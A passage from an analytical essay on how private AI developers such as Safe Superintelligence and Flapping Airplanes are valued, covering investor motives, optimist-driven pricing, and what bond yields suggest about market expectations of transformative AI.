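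In the formula, this motive lowers the required return. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a related effect in listed shares. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts an ordinary household's consumption by a quarter, so households buy AI shares as partial insurance. If the chance of such a leap is 1 per cent in each period, the ratio of price to dividends is roughly twice as high for AI shares as for other shares. The result applies more directly to Nvidia's shares than to Safe Superintelligence's, because households in the model can't buy stakes in private companies. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that one of its later propositions is wrong as stated. The paper illustrates how the motive could work but doesn't show how much of any price it explains.

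An investor may also have several of these motives at once. For example, one might want to partly hedge an OpenAI stake, expect to recover half the money through a sale if the research fails, and think a funding round at a higher price is likely within a year. That investor could accept a valuation that no plausible forecast of superintelligence would justify on its own.

### Which investors set the price

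A chip maker's willingness to pay is even weaker evidence of a developer's prospects, because the chip maker earns something besides the return on its shares. In the earlier example, Nvidia recovered almost a third of its $5 billion as gross profit on chips. If it had invested at a valuation of $32 billion, the effective price would have been about $22 billion, and it would have needed a 23 per cent chance of the developer being worth $1 trillion in ten years, instead of 33 per cent. In a chip shortage, Nvidia's extra benefit is mainly early knowledge of the research, which no outsider can value.

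Nvidia's actual price is unknown. FutureSearch's median forecast for Safe Superintelligence's most recently reported valuation at the end of 2027 is still $32 billion, with a range from $31 billion to $110 billion. FutureSearch puts about half of the probability at exactly $32 billion because the company may raise money again without publishing a new figure, so the median doesn't imply that the company's value will stay the same.

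Even among investors who care only about returns, the price reflects the views of the most optimistic. Edward Miller explained why in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). When people disagree about an asset's value and the pessimists can't bet against it, the optimists buy it and set the price. Wider disagreement then raises the price, even if average opinion stays the same. In the stock market, a pessimist can borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Hardly anyone can do this with shares in a private start-up, so a pessimist doesn't invest.

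Suppose twenty investors put Safe Superintelligence's chance of reaching $1 trillion in five years at 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 20 per cent, and the company needs money from four of them. The fourth most optimistic puts the chance at 17 per cent and would invest at a valuation of up to $41 billion. The average estimate is 10.5 per cent, which justifies a valuation of $25 billion. An analyst who worked backwards from $41 billion would conclude that investors gave the company a 17 per cent chance, although 16 of the 20 thought the chance was lower.

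The price of Thinking Machines Lab, for example, did not reflect one investor's poor opinion of its pitch. According to Derek Thompson's reporting, which Etzioni cites, the investor called it "the most absurd pitch meeting" because Murati would not answer questions about what she was building. The company still raised $2 billion.

Experienced investors reduce the bias by lowering their bids, because they know that the highest bidder has often bid too much. Founders also reduce it when they take a lower price from an investor whose help or reputation they want, as they sometimes do. But some bias probably remains when investors have no product or sales to help them correct one another's estimates. It should be larger for Safe Superintelligence, which has published nothing, than for Reflection, whose model anyone can test.

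### Flapping Airplanes' fourfold rise

Flapping Airplanes was valued at $1.5 billion in its January 2026 round and $6 billion in its October round. Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones* (2026) dates the October round to the 21st. If both figures are post-money, the share price rose about 3.3-fold, because $1 billion of the October valuation was new capital.

Part of that increase can occur without any good news, because an investor who requires 20 per cent a year can pay 15 per cent more when success is nine months closer. The remaining 2.9-fold increase must come from other terms in the formula or from more eager bidders. If only the expected date had changed, it would have moved almost six years closer. If only investors' confidence had changed, the chance of $1 trillion in ten years needed to justify the whole company's valuation would have risen from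 about 1.5 to about 6 per cent. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely, and a change of a few percentage points can multiply the price.

The public evidence of progress is thin. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* reports that the founders say they have built a single program that can train a model, run it for users and play video games at the same time on a graphics chip. If true, this is skilled engineering, but it doesn't show that the company's models can learn from much less data. Asher Spector, a co-founder, has said that a model a million times more data-efficient would probably be a million times easier to put to use in the economy. This describes how valuable success would be, but not how likely it is or when it might come. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported in January that the team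 was concentrating on research and would turn to applications later.

Sequoia, GV and Index invested in both rounds. They have probably seen unpublished results, so their decision to invest again is mild evidence that the work is going well. But a higher price also raised the reported value of the shares they had bought in January, so they had less reason than a new investor to resist it. Lux Capital's decision to co-lead the October round may be better evidence, because Lux was not among the reported leaders in January.

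Other developers' prices rose at similar rates, which suggests a common cause. Mirendil went from about $1 billion in June to talks at $5 billion. Investors discussed tripling Reflection's 2025 valuation and more than tripling Thinking Machines'. These companies use different methods and are unlikely to have all made comparable breakthroughs in the same year. Most of the increase probably came from Anthropic's success and from investors having more money to put into the next such company. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose even faster in a calmer market. The Information reported that it had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. Seven months later, it was valued at $32 billion.

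### What interest rates add

Bond prices offer a check on venture investors because far more people trade bonds, including people who can bet against the prevailing view. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise if markets expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer more to attract lenders. The textbook relation is:

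real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + growth ÷ σ

Here σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. With impatience of 1 per cent, no risk of extinction and σ equal to 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that remains under human control by growth of 30 per cent, which gives a rate of 31 per cent.

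Chow and colleagues tested whether higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates, and found that it does. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts from 89 countries. In an earlier essay, they had noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. They regard share prices as a worse guide, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

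*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) proposes looking at interest rates and asset prices together. If transformative AI were coming, interest rates should be high, as should the prices of AI companies and of whatever AI needs, while companies that AI could replace should be cheap. The prices of AI companies have since risen enormously, but the evidence from interest rates is harder to interpret.

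*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The simple theory predicts that good news about AI would instead raise yields.

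In the simplest model, the average release reduced expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. The size of the effect isn't settled. In an earlier version from September 2025, which covered fewer releases and slightly different companies, Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the chance of an extreme outcome fell by about 0.2 points.

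Other explanations don't require investors to have become gloomier about growth. AI might shift income towards wealthy households that save more, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that models growth rising from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 to more than 20 per cent. If that happened, 20 per cent would be too low a required return for a risky start-up, and justifying Safe Superintelligence's price would require a higher chance of success than the table above shows. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result, that expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates. The direction of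 the effect evidently depends on assumptions about who gains from AI.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly brought new medicines and services, for example, people might want to save for them instead of spending now.

Long-term interest rates also respond little to a moderate probability of very fast growth. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the economy will grow 30 per cent a year for 30 years. People would then be about 2,600 times as rich, and a fixed payment from a bond would be worth almost nothing to them. That chance would lower the price of a 30-year bond by about 10 per cent, which raises its yearly yield by only 0.35 percentage points. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a rise that small. Low rates are therefore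 good evidence against near-certainty that AI will soon transform the economy, but weak evidence against a 10 per cent chance of it.

Low interest rates are consistent with Safe Superintelligence's price. A developer worth $1 trillion might need $30 billion of yearly revenue, about 0.03 per cent of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Anthropic is already worth more than $1 trillion, though the world economy is growing nowhere near 30 per cent a year. An investor could expect AI to change the economy slowly, as low interest rates suggest, and still expect one of these developers to become a very large company.
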